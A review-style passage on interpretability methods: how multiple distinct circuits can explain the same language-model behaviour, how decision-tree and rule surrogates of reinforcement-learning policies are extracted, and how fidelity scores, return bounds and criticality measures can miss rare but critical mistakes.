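Nobody can list every circuit in a language model, but researchers can search for a second one that differs from the first. In *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026) found one circuit in GPT-2 for sentences like the one about John and Mary, then searched again with a penalty for reusing its edges. The two circuits had 1,158 and 1,289 edges and shared only 96, or 4.1% of all the edges in either. With the rest of the network's edges set to zero, each circuit ranked the correct name higher in every test. Even without the penalty, 20 searches from different random starting points produced circuits that averaged 987 edges but had only 20 edges in common.

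The overlap between circuits depends on how much of the model's behaviour they have to reproduce. With another search method, the least similar pair shared 6.4% of their edges when the circuits only had to choose the right name, and 34% when they had to match the model's probabilities for every possible next token. Defining the behaviour narrowly therefore explains some of the multiplicity, but the broader definition still did not produce a unique circuit.

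Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, tested groups of neurons in three models with 1 to 1.7 billion parameters. One question was "Who killed the father of the main character of The Lion King?" (Scar). Yavuz selected 12 neurons and gave them the activity they had when the model answered "Who is the main character of The Lion King?" The model then answered the original question with "Simba", the intermediate answer. Across the three models, this kind of change made the model prefer the intermediate answer in 28 of 32 cases, while changing 12 random neurons never did.

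Yavuz then tested all 4,096 subsets of each group. In 17 of the 28 successful cases, two subsets with no neurons in common could each change the answer. Such pairs were more common when the correct answer had only a small lead over the intermediate one. They existed in 13 of 15 cases where the lead was less than 4 points in the model's raw scores, but in only 4 of 13 cases where it was larger. Yavuz chose the cut-off of 4 after seeing some of the results, so this finding is exploratory.

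Simple arithmetic could produce the same pattern. Suppose each of the 12 neurons reduces the lead by one point. If the lead is 2.5, any three neurons are enough, so four separate groups can each change the answer. If the lead is 6.5, it takes seven neurons, and any two groups of seven must overlap. A group may therefore look unique because the model is confident and the pool of candidates is small, rather than because only those neurons can carry out the mechanism.

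### Whether different circuits are interchangeable

If different circuits do the same work, it may matter little which one an analyst finds. Two studies from 2026 disagree about this.

*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) studied five Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. In the main task, the model has to continue a sequence such as "A B C D … A B C" with D. The researchers drew the words from one of four frequency bands, or from all four together, and searched for circuits in three samples per condition. This gave them 75 circuits.

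The researchers concluded that circuits from different bands carried out the same computation, even though their edges differed. To test whether these differences meant that the models handle rare and common words differently, they added the edges found in only one condition to the edges shared by all five. The additions improved accuracy in other conditions 81–97% as much as in the condition they came from. In the four larger models, edges that appeared in at least three of the five conditions performed almost as well as the full circuits.

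To check that their method could detect a real difference, they also trained small models to either copy an answer from the prompt or recall a memorised one, depending on the first token. Edges specific to one route gave no benefit on the other.

Mahale (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity*, asked whether two competent analysts would reach the same conclusion about one system. They would need to if a company used circuits in the technical documentation that the EU's AI Act requires. Mahale studied GPT-2 small on the task with two names and varied seven choices, including the search method, the type of ablation and the metric for scoring circuits, using only options from published code. A fixed program turned each circuit into a short statement about which layers mattered most and how many components were involved.

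Of 15,840 combinations of choices, 7,561 produced a statement, and 73.2% of pairs of these statements differed. The most common statement was that the behaviour came mainly from early layers, and the next most common was that it came mainly from late layers. Much of the disagreement came from differences in circuit size. When Mahale compared circuits of equal size and considered only the layers, 27.1% of pairs still disagreed, compared with 38.2% for random sets of edges, so the circuits did carry some information.

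Mahale also concluded that the circuits were not interchangeable, because they succeeded on different examples.

| | Makou and colleagues | Mahale |
|---|---|---|
| Models | Five Pythia models | GPT-2 small |
| What varied | Word frequency and sample | Seven analytic choices |
| Circuit accuracy | At least 80% of the model's own, above 70 million parameters | From 51% to 95%, rising with circuit size |
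| Typical overlap in edges | 37–79%, depending on the model | 4% |
| Examples on which two circuits were both right or both wrong | 78–93%, above 70 million parameters | 60% |

The quality of the circuits explains part of the contrast. A third of Mahale's circuits had only ten edges, and circuits of the least accurate sizes did little better than guessing between two names. Circuits that guess will not succeed on the same examples. But Mahale also calculated Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when two circuits agree only as often as expected by chance given their accuracies, and 1 when they always agree. It was 0.015 overall and stayed below 0.05 even for the largest and most accurate circuits.

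The way each study measures agreement may explain more of the difference between their results. Makou and colleagues report raw agreement, without correcting for chance. Their circuits above 70 million parameters had average accuracies of about 86–96%. If two circuits made independent errors, they would both be right or both be wrong on 76% of examples at 86% accuracy, and on 92% at 96% accuracy. The observed agreement of 78–93% is barely higher, so kappa might be low for these circuits too. Both studies may have found circuits with similar average performance that fail on different examples. Makou and colleagues call circuits interchangeable when their performance carries over between conditions, while Mahale expects them to succeed on the same examples.

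The task itself is unlikely to be the main cause. Chen and colleagues used the same kind of sentences as Mahale and found two nearly separate circuits that were right on every example, so the two always agreed. But their test only checked which of two names each circuit ranked higher, so the circuits could still differ in the probabilities they gave to other words.

The choice of intervention affects which circuits researchers find and how well those circuits perform. Makou and colleagues searched for circuits using values from altered prompts. When they tested with zeros instead, accuracy in the three largest models fell almost to chance. Yavuz found a similar difference in a smaller model that answered questions about capital cities. Setting 12 neurons to zero reduced the model's preference for the right answer by 27%, but giving them their values from other questions had almost no effect.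 The model relied on the neurons' signal, but their activity was nearly the same for every question, so there was no evidence that it carried information about a particular city.

Mahale mixed several interventions and metrics, which may have lowered the agreement. But fixing the type of ablation reduced the disagreement between statements only from 73.2% to 70.1%, and fixing the metric reduced it to 59.4%. A more direct comparison would apply one intervention and one metric to accurate circuits from both studies, and calculate both kappa and transfer between conditions.

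### Does an explanation have to be unique?

One reply is that explanations only need to be useful. Méloux and colleagues note that an engineer who wants to predict and control a network may not need a unique account of it. If two explanations predict the same result for every intervention the engineer might make, choosing the wrong one does no harm. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (2025) adds that a mechanism can have correct descriptions at several levels, none more real than the others. This resolves conflicts between a detailed description and an abstract one, but not the conflicts Méloux and colleagues found, because they compared explanations with the same purpose and level of detail.

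Rival explanations can also predict different results for the same intervention. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) gives an example that we can adapt to the delivery vehicle. Suppose two internal units, A and B, both switch on in fog, and the vehicle slows down if either is on. Circuits with only A, only B, or both all reproduce the vehicle's behaviour. If we prefer the smallest circuit, we reject the one with both units, which is the only complete account, and we still can't choose between the other two. An engineer who believed the A-only circuit might switch A off to stop the vehicle slowing in fog, but B would still slow it down.

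Stricter tests can settle this case. If the engineer forces A on in clear weather, the vehicle slows down, which the B-only circuit does not predict. Forcing B on rules out the A-only circuit in the same way. When at least one candidate is fully correct, adding interventions to the test can only reduce the number of candidates that pass. In a large network, it is hard to know which interventions to try, because some alternative pathways may be active only in certain contexts. *Position* (2026) argues that researchers should state assumptions of this kind, for example that changing one component does not activate a dormant parallel circuit.

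Another approach is to make the search for circuits more stable. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, found that small changes to the input data or settings can yield very different circuits. *Certified Circuits* (2026) aims to guarantee that the circuit stays the same when the data change by a limited amount. This would help two analysts reach the same result, but a stable method could still return the same circuit every time when others also fit. When several explanations fit, *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends reporting all of them.

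### Where rival explanations disagree about new inputs

Explanations that agree on every tested input can make different predictions when an input separates components that normally act together. If dust switches on unit A but not B, the vehicle will slow down in dust. The A-only circuit and the circuit with both units predict this, while the B-only circuit does not. Testing in fog and clear weather would not reveal the difference, because A and B are always both on or both off in those conditions.

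The two accounts of the XOR network also give different predictions for inputs between 0 and 1. For inputs of 0.6 and 0, h₁ is 0.2 and h₂ is 1.8. Their sum is 2, so the network outputs 1. The high-threshold account predicts this correctly because both units are below 2. The low-threshold account predicts 0 because h₁ is below 0.5.

Similar errors occur in language models, because a circuit run on its own is a simplified copy of the network and, like any surrogate, can fail on unfamiliar inputs. In the largest model that Makou and colleagues studied, circuits found with more common words were right on only 71.7% of sequences of rarer words, while the full model was right on at least 92.9% in every frequency band. An analyst who used one of these circuits to predict the model's behaviour would expect far too many failures on rarer words. Circuits found with rarer words generalised better and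 were right on 92.1% of sequences of more common words.

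## What surrogate fidelity measures

Unlike a circuit, which researchers look for inside a network, a surrogate is a separate model they build to copy what the network does. The meaning of its fidelity score depends on which states the evaluator uses and what the surrogate is for.

### Extracting a surrogate from a policy

Suppose the delivery company wants a decision tree that imitates its controller. An engineer can extract one in three steps:

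1. Run the controller and record the states it enters.
2. Label each state with the action the controller takes there.
3. Fit a tree to these pairs. The fitting algorithm finds the split, such as "fuel below 20%", that best separates the actions, then repeats the search within each branch until the tree reaches a size limit.

A tree that makes few errors on these records can still drive badly. The controller stays in its lane, so the records contain no states near the edge of the road. If the tree turns too little on a bend, the vehicle drifts toward the edge, where the tree has no examples and may make a worse mistake. Bewley (2020), in *Am I Building a White Box Agent or Interpreting a Black Box*, explains that small differences in action gradually lead two policies into separate regions of the state space, which is called covariate shift.

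DAgger, an algorithm that Ross and colleagues published in 2011, addresses this with two more steps:

4. Let the tree drive and record the states it enters.
5. Ask the controller what it would do in those states, add the answers to the data, fit a new tree and return to step 4.

After a few rounds, the data include states near the edge of the road, labelled with the controller's corrections. VIPER, which Bastani and colleagues introduced in 2018, uses this kind of loop to extract decision trees, guided by the controller's estimates of future reward. Later extraction methods build on both the loop and VIPER. Relabelling works only if the engineer can query the controller in any state, so an outsider who has only a log of its past actions must stop at step 3.

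### Fidelity on different sets of states

When a policy chooses from a fixed list of actions, fidelity is the probability that the surrogate and the system choose the same one:

F(μ) = P( g(s) = f(s) ), with s drawn from μ

Here f is the system, g is the surrogate and μ is a distribution of states. If the actions are continuous, such as steering angles, f and g rarely agree exactly, so evaluators can use the average squared difference instead.

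Bewley describes three choices of μ. An evaluator can use the states the system enters, which is the usual choice, or the states the surrogate enters, which include situations its own mistakes lead to. An evaluator can also select states of particular interest, such as those where the action has a large effect on return.

Similarity of return and similarity of occupancy (over states and actions together) are different measures again.

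These measures can rank the same two surrogates differently. Suppose a vehicle makes ten decisions on a trip. It first chooses between the main road and the coast road, then chooses whether to drive fast or slowly at each of nine stages. Every stage earns 1, except that driving slowly on the main road earns 0. The system takes the main road and drives fast, for a return of 9. If someone placed it on the coast road, it would drive slowly.

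The coast surrogate takes the coast road and drives fast everywhere. The main-road surrogate takes the main road but drives slowly at three of the nine stages.

| Measure | Coast surrogate | Main-road surrogate | Closer to the system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fidelity on the system's states | 90% | 70% | Coast |
| Fidelity on the surrogate's own states | 0% | 70% | Main-road |
| Fidelity at the fork alone | 0% | 100% | Main-road |
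| Difference in return | 0 | 3 | Coast |
| Overlap in occupancy | 0% | 70% | Main-road |

In the ten states the system visits, the coast surrogate is wrong only at the fork. But that one mistake takes it to a road where it disagrees with the system at every stage. Its return matches the system's only because the two roads happen to give the same total reward.

Bewley notes that a surrogate with exactly the same occupancy as the system would be the same policy and so would score perfectly on every measure. This holds only for states the policies reach. "Go to the coin" and "go right" produced the same occupancy on CoinRun's original levels but differed once the coin moved. A small readable model can rarely match occupancy exactly, and Bewley warns that getting closer to a match may not improve fidelity or return.

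### A readable agent or an account of an opaque one

In 1995, Andrews and colleagues proposed four criteria for rules extracted from a neural network: fidelity to the network, accuracy on the task, consistency when the training conditions vary, and comprehensibility. Bewley revives the fidelity–accuracy dilemma, an objection Zhi-Hua Zhou made in 2004. Suppose a network wrongly predicts that a borrower will repay. A surrogate can either copy the mistake, which improves its fidelity, or correct it, which improves its accuracy.

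Zhou argued that researchers should choose one criterion according to their purpose and ignore the other. Researchers who want to replace the network with readable rules should aim for accuracy, and can discard the network after using it to train the surrogate. They should aim for fidelity if they will keep using the network and want to understand it. In that case, a surrogate that outperforms the network is a problem because it hides the network's weaknesses. Eshbaugh's surrogate for house prices had this problem in the highest income group.

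Bewley extends the argument to agents. A decision process has no list of correct actions, so return replaces accuracy. Researchers should ask whether they are building a readable agent (a "white box") or interpreting an opaque one (a "black box").

Two experiments that Bewley cites show how far fidelity and return can diverge. Coppens and colleagues trained a decision tree to imitate an agent playing a Mario game. As the tree grew, its reward levelled off about 30% below the agent's, and a final doubling in size brought no improvement. In Bewley's earlier work on simulated driving, the largest trees matched the original policies on more than 99.9% of unseen test cases, but medium-sized trees were about twice as effective at avoiding crashes.

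Letting a surrogate act can reveal a mismatch with the system, so Bewley seems too strict in concluding that researchers who want to interpret a system should not test a surrogate this way. Bewley compares such a test to fielding sports analytics software in a football match. But by the performance-difference identity, if the surrogate and the system have different expected returns, they must act differently in some state that the surrogate reaches. A large gap in return, in either direction, therefore proves a mismatch, even if the surrogate has high fidelity on the system's states. A small gap proves little, as the coast surrogate shows.

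The purpose also determines how useful a proof about a surrogate is. If a company verifies that an extracted tree never drives off the road, the proof covers the deployed system only if the company deploys the tree, because the original network is a different policy. Bewley raises this concern about VIPER in particular, because its trees learn from states that they reach themselves, which may not be typical of the states the network reaches.

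### What recent studies report

Four papers from 2026 extract surrogates from trained policies, and none relabels the states its surrogate reaches. They differ in what they count as success.

Farooq and Iqbal (2026), in *Formal Verification of Learned Multi-Agent Communication Policies via Decision Tree Distillation*, copied the policies of simulated drones that cooperate to capture targets on a grid into decision trees. Their purpose was interpretation, since they wanted to check the safety of the original networks by verifying the trees. Qian, Guo and Zhao (2026), in *ReShap*, copied agents that play two Atari games and land a spacecraft in the LunarLander simulation. Qian and Zhao (2026) present an earlier method in *Interpret Policies in Deep Reinforcement Learning using SILVER with RL-Guided Labeling*. It fitted surrogates to a small number of states near the boundaries between actions,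 36 for the game MsPacman and 153 for RoadRunner.

*Critic-Driven Voronoi-Quantization for Distilling Deep RL Policies to Explainable Models* (Deproost, Steckelmacher and Nowé, 2026) divides the state space into regions and fits a linear rule in each. It adds regions where the original agent's critic assigns low values to the surrogate's actions.

The table shows some of their results. DQN and PPO are standard training algorithms.

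| Study and surrogate | Action agreement | Performance |
|---|---|---|
| Farooq and Iqbal, tree for five drones | 97.9% | Captures all targets in 43.8% of episodes (system: 48.2%) |
| Qian and colleagues, tree for a DQN lander | 78.0% | 45.6% of the system's return |
| Qian and colleagues, logistic regression for the same lander | 73.0% | 198.4% of the system's return |
| Qian and Zhao, logistic regression for a PPO agent in MsPacman | 82.9% | Well below the system |
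| Qian and Zhao, tree for a DQN agent in RoadRunner | 54.7% | Above the system |
| Deproost and colleagues, linear rules for a two-legged walker | Not reported | 72% of the system's return |

The two lander surrogates have similar fidelity, but one gets less than half the system's return, while the other, a logistic regression, gets almost twice the system's return. Qian and colleagues treat return as the main measure and fidelity as a secondary one, which is reasonable for someone who wants a readable lander. But they also present their surrogates as reflecting the agent's actual behaviour. For that purpose, the logistic regression's high return is a defect, because an engineer who relied on it would expect the original lander to perform far better than it does.

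Qian and Zhao likewise note that fidelity reflects alignment with the original policy, not task performance. They average agreement over 100 episodes, but their formula uses a set of states without specifying which policy should generate them. As the fork example shows, the choice of policy can change a surrogate's fidelity from 90% to zero.

Deproost and colleagues measure return and the number of linear rules. Their walker needed about 117 rules on average, compared with 364 when they placed new regions at random, and it also achieved a higher return. These results are useful evidence for building a smaller controller, but they do not show whether the surrogate walks in the same way as the original.

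Farooq and Iqbal give the most detailed account of fidelity. They tested their trees on 20,000 state-action pairs held out from fitting. Of the disagreements between the trees and the original networks, 68% were in crowded areas, and only 7% were in states where another drone was within two cells. They argue that this explains why the trees predicted safety more accurately than success at capturing targets. The model they built from the trees had a collision probability of 0.3%, and the original networks collided in 0.2% of simulated episodes.

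The 7% figure is a share of all disagreements, not an error rate, so it is less reassuring than it looks. The trees disagree with the networks on 2.1% of decisions, so disagreements close to another drone make up about 0.15% of all decisions. If drones are that close in 10% of states, the trees disagree with the networks in 1.5% of those states, but if they are that close in only 1% of states, the rate is about 15%. The separate simulation of the original networks is therefore better evidence of safety than the location of the disagreements, and fidelity alone gives no useful limit on collision risk here.

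High fidelity may also require a tree too large to read easily. Farooq and Iqbal's trees had about 1,800 internal nodes, and for auditing they recommend extracting parts with 8 to 15 nodes. A tree of the same depth matched only 78.2% of actions when it used the drones' raw observations instead of features the researchers had designed. Qian and colleagues print trees cut to three levels so that people can read them, but they report fidelity only for the full trees.

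### Local surrogates and target-model skill

Some surrogates, called local surrogates, are meant to explain a single decision. LIME, a widely used method, samples altered versions of one input, queries the system on each, and fits a linear model that gives more weight to samples close to the original. Burger (2026), in *Target-Model Skill in Explainable AI*, shows that a local surrogate can have high average fidelity but poor fidelity at the input it is supposed to explain.

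Burger trained a small network to separate two classes of points arranged in interlocking crescents. He chose 50 points where the network gave each class a probability of about one half. Around each, he sampled 3,000 nearby points to fit a logistic surrogate and 4,500 more to evaluate it. For a surrogate g and a network f, the fidelity loss is the average squared difference between their probabilities:

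D(g, f) = E[ (g(x) − f(x))² ]

The size of this loss is hard to judge on its own, so Burger defines target-model skill by comparing it with the loss of a reference predictor r:

skill = 1 − D(g, f) / D(r, f)

Eshbaugh's fidelity score is the special case in which r is the network's average output on the evaluation data. A skill of 1 means the surrogate matches the network exactly, 0 means it does no better than the reference, and a negative value means it does worse. Suppose the network gives two points probabilities of 0.2 and 0.8, and the surrogate gives them 0.3 and 0.7. The surrogate's loss is 0.01. A reference that always predicts 0.5 has a loss of 0.09, so the skill is 0.89.

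Burger's reference always predicted the network's average probability on the samples used for fitting. The table gives averages over the 50 points.

| Distance from the explained point | Share of evaluation samples | Fidelity loss | Skill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.3 | 4.3% | 0.1094 | 0.258 |
| 0.3 to 0.7 | 17.4% | 0.0838 | 0.580 |
| 0.7 or more | 78.3% | 0.0437 | 0.795 |
| All samples | 100% | 0.0536 | 0.742 |

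The overall loss is an average of the regional losses, weighted by each region's share of the samples. Only 4.3% of the samples were close to the explained point, so the large errors there hardly affected the overall score. At the explained points themselves, the surrogate's probability differed from the network's by 0.19 on average. With an error of that size, the surrogate could give one class a probability of about 0.69 when the network gives it 0.5.

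The experiment's design makes this problem severe. All 50 points lay on the network's decision boundary, where its output changes quickly. The samples also had a standard deviation of 1 in each direction, in a data set only about three units across, so the surrogate was hardly local. A narrower spread would probably reduce the gap. But the weighting problem applies to any average, including the fidelity of a whole policy.

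Skill is also useful for policies if an evaluator replaces the squared loss with the share of states in which two policies disagree, and uses "always take the system's most common action" as the reference. In the fog example, the surrogate "always drive fast" has a fidelity of 99%, but its skill is zero because it is identical to the reference. Some of Qian and colleagues' Atari agents took the same action in every recorded state. Any sensible surrogate matches such an agent perfectly, but so does the reference, so the skill formula divides by zero and skill is undefined. The researchers rightly treat those cases as uninformative.

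Equal fidelity does not guarantee equal explanations either. In another experiment, Burger fitted linear surrogates to a random forest's predictions for 250 people in census data. Drawing a new sample of similar people changed the most important feature in 8% of cases. Shuffling each feature separately within the sample changed it in 20.4% of cases, yet the average fidelity loss rose only from 0.0064 to 0.0066. The surrogates of one fixed model can therefore form their own Rashomon set.

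### Rule sets that match when actions do not

An auditor might try to compare two systems by extracting rules from each and checking whether the rules match. In *Auditability Is Not One Property*, Liu (2026) tested this idea on CartPole, where a policy pushes a cart left or right to keep a pole upright for up to 500 steps. Each step earns a reward of 1, so the maximum return is 500.

Liu trained eight networks from different seeds and divided each of the four state variables into four bins, which gives 256 cells. A rule links a cell to an action, for example "if the pole leans slightly right and the cart is moving slowly, push right". Liu accepted a rule if the network had taken that action in the cell at least eight times during training and on at least 70% of its visits there.

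Two of the networks shared 77 of the roughly 133 distinct rules across both their sets, an overlap of 0.58. Wherever both sets had a rule for the same cell, the rules recommended the same action. Liu then collected 5,000 new states from each network's own episodes and found that the two networks chose the same action in 51.4% of the 10,000 states. Predicting each network's most common action in its own episodes would have been right 51.3% of the time, so the skill relative to that baseline is about 0.001.

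One policy had an average return of 500 and the other about 131. Because they were not near-equal, this result does not show that near-equal policies with matching rules behave differently.

Arithmetic also almost guarantees that the agreement figure is close to the baseline. In the weaker network's episodes, the stronger network would have pushed left in 4,994 of the 5,000 states, while the weaker one pushed left 2,604 times. In the stronger network's episodes, the weaker network would have pushed right every time, while the stronger one did so 2,528 times. Each network balanced the pole with a mixture of left and right pushes, but in the other's states it would have pushed almost always in one direction. Agreement therefore had to be about (2,604 + 2,528) / 10,000, or 51.3%, which is how Liu calculated the baseline. The two policies differed systematically, although policies that behaved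 independently could produce the same figure.

The coarse bins help explain how the rules could match so well. Liu points out that two policies can share a rule for a cell and still disagree on nearly every state inside it. Even if both visited the same states in a cell and followed the shared rule 70% of the time, they could disagree on up to 60% of those states. The rules also came from actions the networks sampled at random during training, whereas the comparison used the final networks' preferred actions.

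Rule sets can also leave states uncovered. Across the eight networks, the rules covered only 48% of steps in new episodes. On the steps they covered, they agreed with their own network 89% of the time on average. An auditor who saw only the 89% would not know that the rules made no prediction for the other 52% of steps.

Liu's results are still a good reason not to infer matching actions from matching rules. A fairer test for near-equal policies would use the four networks that reached the maximum return of 500, extract rules from their final actions with finer bins, and check whether pairs that share more rules also agree on more states.

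## How a faithful surrogate can be wrong in rare critical states

A surrogate can copy almost every decision a system makes and still be wrong in every state where a mistake does serious harm. Suppose a warehouse vehicle runs in episodes of 200 steps, with a return of 100 in each. In one episode in 1,000, a person walks into its path for one step. The system brakes, and not braking would reduce the return by 20. An engineer fits a surrogate that doesn't brake for the person but copies every other decision.

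The surrogate disagrees with the system only when a person is in the path, which happens in one step out of 200,000. It therefore agrees with the system on 99.9995% of steps, but its fidelity in the critical states is zero. Its average return is still 99.98, because its return falls from 100 to 80 in only one episode out of 1,000.

A test of 1,000 episodes has a 37% chance (0.999¹⁰⁰⁰) of missing the fault because nobody steps into the path. An evaluator needs 2,995 episodes for a 95% chance of seeing the case at least once. A test of that length would typically contain about three disagreements in 599,000 steps, which disappear when the evaluator rounds the fidelity score.

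A reasonable fitting algorithm could produce this surrogate. Records of 1,000 episodes contain one example of braking on average, and an algorithm fitting a decision tree with a size limit places splits where they correct the most errors. A split for people in the path would correct one error in 200,000.

With a tolerance of 0.02, the surrogate is a near-equal policy in the same Rashomon set as the system. If it chose a slightly better action in another state, the two returns could be equal. High fidelity and equal return therefore don't rule out a wrong action in a rare critical state.

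Conversely, if the system never brakes and the surrogate does, fidelity is still 99.9995%, but an auditor who reads "brake if a person is ahead" in the surrogate will wrongly conclude that the vehicle is safe.

### What a disagreement rate guarantees about return

An evaluator who knows how often two policies disagree can limit how far their returns differ. Garrido-Merchán (2026), in *From Black Box to Executable Logic*, proves the following bound for any deterministic surrogate g of a deterministic system f:

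|J(f) − J(g)| ≤ 2 · R_max · ε / (1 − γ)²

R_max is the largest reward or penalty possible in one step, and ε is the disagreement rate, weighted by the system's occupancy. The proof starts from the performance-difference identity, in which only states where the policies disagree contribute. Those states have a total occupancy of ε. Every return lies between −R_max/(1 − γ) and R_max/(1 − γ), so one different action can change it by at most 2 · R_max/(1 − γ). The identity contains another factor of 1/(1 − γ), which is why 1 − γ is squared in the bound.

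At γ = 0.99, the bound is 20,000 · R_max · ε. At a disagreement rate of 1%, it equals 200 · R_max, which is also the largest possible difference between any two policies. The bound therefore gives no guarantee once disagreement reaches 1%. Farooq and Iqbal's drone trees matched 97.9% of actions, so the bound would not give a guarantee for them at this discount factor.

The bound is so loose because it assumes that every disagreement causes the largest possible loss. If the largest penalty in one step is 20, the bound assumes a loss of 4,000 for each failure to brake, which is 200 times the actual loss.

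### Weighting each disagreement by its cost

Garrido-Merchán's advantage-gap certificate replaces the highest possible price with the actual one:

|J(f) − J(g)| ≤ (1 / (1 − γ)) Σₛ d^f(s) |A^g(s, f(s))|

The sum covers only the states where the two policies disagree. The occupancy of state s under the system is d^f(s). The advantage A^g(s, f(s)) is what the surrogate would gain or lose by taking the system's action once and then returning to its own policy.

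Suppose γ = 0.99, R_max = 1, and the policies disagree in two states, each with an occupancy of 0.01. The choice of action changes the return by 0.001 in one state and by 0.1 in the other. The certificate is (0.01 × 0.001 + 0.01 × 0.1) / 0.01 = 0.101, while the worst-case bound is 400.

Garrido-Merchán tested both on a small grid where an agent has to fetch a key, unlock a door and reach a goal. The agent earns 1 for reaching the goal and loses 0.01 per step. An algorithm turned each trained network into an ordered list of rules in the programming language Prolog, such as "if there is a path to the goal, follow it". The task has only 16,944 reachable states, so Garrido-Merchán could calculate every occupancy and advantage exactly.

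Of the 30 networks, 15 were fully trained and 15 stopped training early. For the second group, another algorithm edited the rules and kept each edit that raised the return. The table gives interquartile means, which leave out the highest and lowest quarters of the results.

| Rules extracted from | Disagreement rate | Worst-case bound | Certificate | Actual difference in return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
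| Fully trained networks | 5.0% | 994 | 0.073 | 0.073 |
| Partly trained networks | 29.2% | 5,780 | 0.739 | 0.366 |
| Partly trained networks, edited rules | 31.5% | 6,240 | 0.573 | 0.573 |

The certificate was below 1, and therefore informative, for the fully trained networks in all 15 seeds. It was tighter than the worst-case bound by a median factor of about 13,700.

The certificate equals the actual difference when all the disagreements favour the same policy. It exceeds the actual difference when some favour the system and others the surrogate, because these partly cancel in the actual difference but add up in the certificate. This happened with the unedited rules from partly trained networks.

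Wherever a surrogate disagreed with a fully trained network, the surrogate did as well or better. The rule lists completed the task in every episode, whereas training stopped once a network's success rate reached 95%. An engineer who read the rules to learn how a network behaves would therefore probably miss any failures it still had.

The certificate requires a finite environment with known rewards and transition probabilities, and a list of every reachable state. Garrido-Merchán considers exact calculation practical for roughly 10,000 to 100,000 states. A real warehouse has no such list, so an evaluator would have to estimate the sum from sampled episodes, which may not include the person.

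The surrogate that never brakes would pass even an exact certificate, because its true loss is only 0.02. But Garrido-Merchán's proof also uses the largest loss from any single disagreement, without weighting it by occupancy. That figure is 20 for the warehouse surrogate, so an evaluator who reported it alongside the certificate would expose the fault.

### Harms that the reward does not price

Return reflects harm only as much as the reward function penalizes it. In the warehouse example, the penalty for hitting a person is a fifth of the vehicle's return from one episode. The penalty would have to be 1,000 for the surrogate's average loss to reach 1% of its return. If the reward function ignored collisions and braking wasted a little time, the surrogate that never brakes would score higher than the system. A fleet running the surrogate for 10,000 episodes a day would still fail to brake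 about ten times a day.

An evaluator can avoid this problem by scoring the harm separately. If the only reward is −1 for each collision, the system's return is 0 and the surrogate's is −0.001 per episode, and rewards for ordinary work don't obscure the difference. The performance-difference identity and the certificate also hold for this reward. Farooq and Iqbal similarly reported their drones' collisions separately from their target captures. But separate scoring only works for harms the evaluator has thought of.

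### Measures of criticality

A critical state is one in which the choice of action greatly changes the outcome. Most measures of this use action values, where Q(s, a) is the expected return from taking action a in state s and following the policy afterwards. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2025) discusses policy summaries, which show people a policy's behaviour in a few selected states, and traces the idea of state importance to Clouse's work in 1996.

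Dan Amir and Ofra Amir's HIGHLIGHTS algorithm (2018) runs simulations and keeps the most important states, with a few steps on either side. According to *From Actions to Words* (2025), HIGHLIGHTS defines importance as the value of the best action minus the value of the worst. *Establishing Appropriate Trust via Critical States* (Huang, Bhatia and colleagues, 2018) subtracts the average value instead. *I Don't Think So* (Amitai and Amir, 2021) uses a version of HIGHLIGHTS that subtracts the second-best value.

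These measures can rank states differently, as some invented values for the warehouse vehicle show:

| State | Drive on | Brake | Steer left | Steer right | Best − worst | Best − average | Best − second best |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person ahead in a narrow aisle | 30 | 50 | 30 | 30 | 20 | 15 | 20 |
| Shelf close on the right | 50 | 50 | 50 | 30 | 20 | 5 | 0 |
| Open floor | 50 | 49 | 50 | 50 | 1 | 0.25 | 0 |

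An evaluator who chooses test states before a surrogate exists should prefer the best-minus-worst gap, because it covers the worst mistake any surrogate could make. Once the surrogate exists, the relevant figure is the difference in value between its action and the system's, so the shelf matters only if the surrogate steers right.

Each of these gaps measures the effect of a single wrong action, after which the policy behaves normally. If a person stood in the aisle for three steps and the vehicle could still stop on the last one, failing to brake only on the first step would do no harm. The gap there would be zero, even though a surrogate that never brakes would hit the person.

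Grushin, Woods and colleagues (2024), in *Criticality and Safety Margins for Reinforcement Learning*, consider mistakes that last more than one step. They define true criticality as the expected loss of reward when random actions replace the policy's own for n steps, and estimate it by running the simulation many times from the same point. In the Atari game Beamrider, one random action usually had little effect, but 16 in a row often did, even in situations that a quick measure rated as unimportant. Random actions are still an imperfect model of a surrogate's errors, because a surrogate may make the same mistake every time.

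Robots with continuous actions need a different measure, since an extreme movement would ruin almost any task at almost any moment. In *Where Small Mistakes Matter*, Ciftci, Kang and colleagues (2026) define criticality as the most damage a small change to the action can do. They train an adversary to make a robot fail by adding small disturbances to its movements, then estimate how much each disturbance raises the risk of failure.

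They also found that when a network learned to stack cubes by ordinary imitation of demonstrations, its errors tended to be larger in more critical states. Giving those states more weight in training reduced the errors there and raised the success rate from 68% to 91% over 100 trials. On a peg-insertion task, the same weighting made no real difference, with success rates of 26% and 25%. An engineer could weight a surrogate's training data in the same way, although the surrogate's average fidelity might fall.

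*Critical-State RL* (2026) defines critical states as groups of situations that a language model can face when it uses software tools over many turns. One group contains every situation in which a function the model needs is missing, so the model has to put off the action and recover later. The paper counts a group as critical only if a check can judge the model's decision within a few turns.

### Whose values to use

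The system's own action values are often the easiest to obtain, but they show what the system treats as critical, which may differ from what is actually critical. A vehicle that never learned about people will assign the same value to braking and continuing, so the state where it is most dangerous will look unimportant. Huang and colleagues call this a false negative. Their example is a self-driving car that treats stopping as critical for pedestrians at a crosswalk, but not for one crossing elsewhere.

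Researchers hoped that people who saw a policy's critical states would notice if one was missing. In a study with 72 participants, they showed most participants sets of critical states from the game Pong, some with deliberate errors. Participants trusted the policy much less when it took a wrong action in one of the states. When a critical state was missing, their trust ratings did not fall significantly. Each condition had only about 12 people, but it makes sense that a wrong action is easier to notice than a missing state.

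Comparing the values of two policies is also problematic because, as Amitai and Amir point out, each agent's values are its own estimates, which may be flawed and on a different scale. Separate summaries of two good agents may also look alike, because both agents rate the same states as important and act correctly in them, even if they behave differently in many others.

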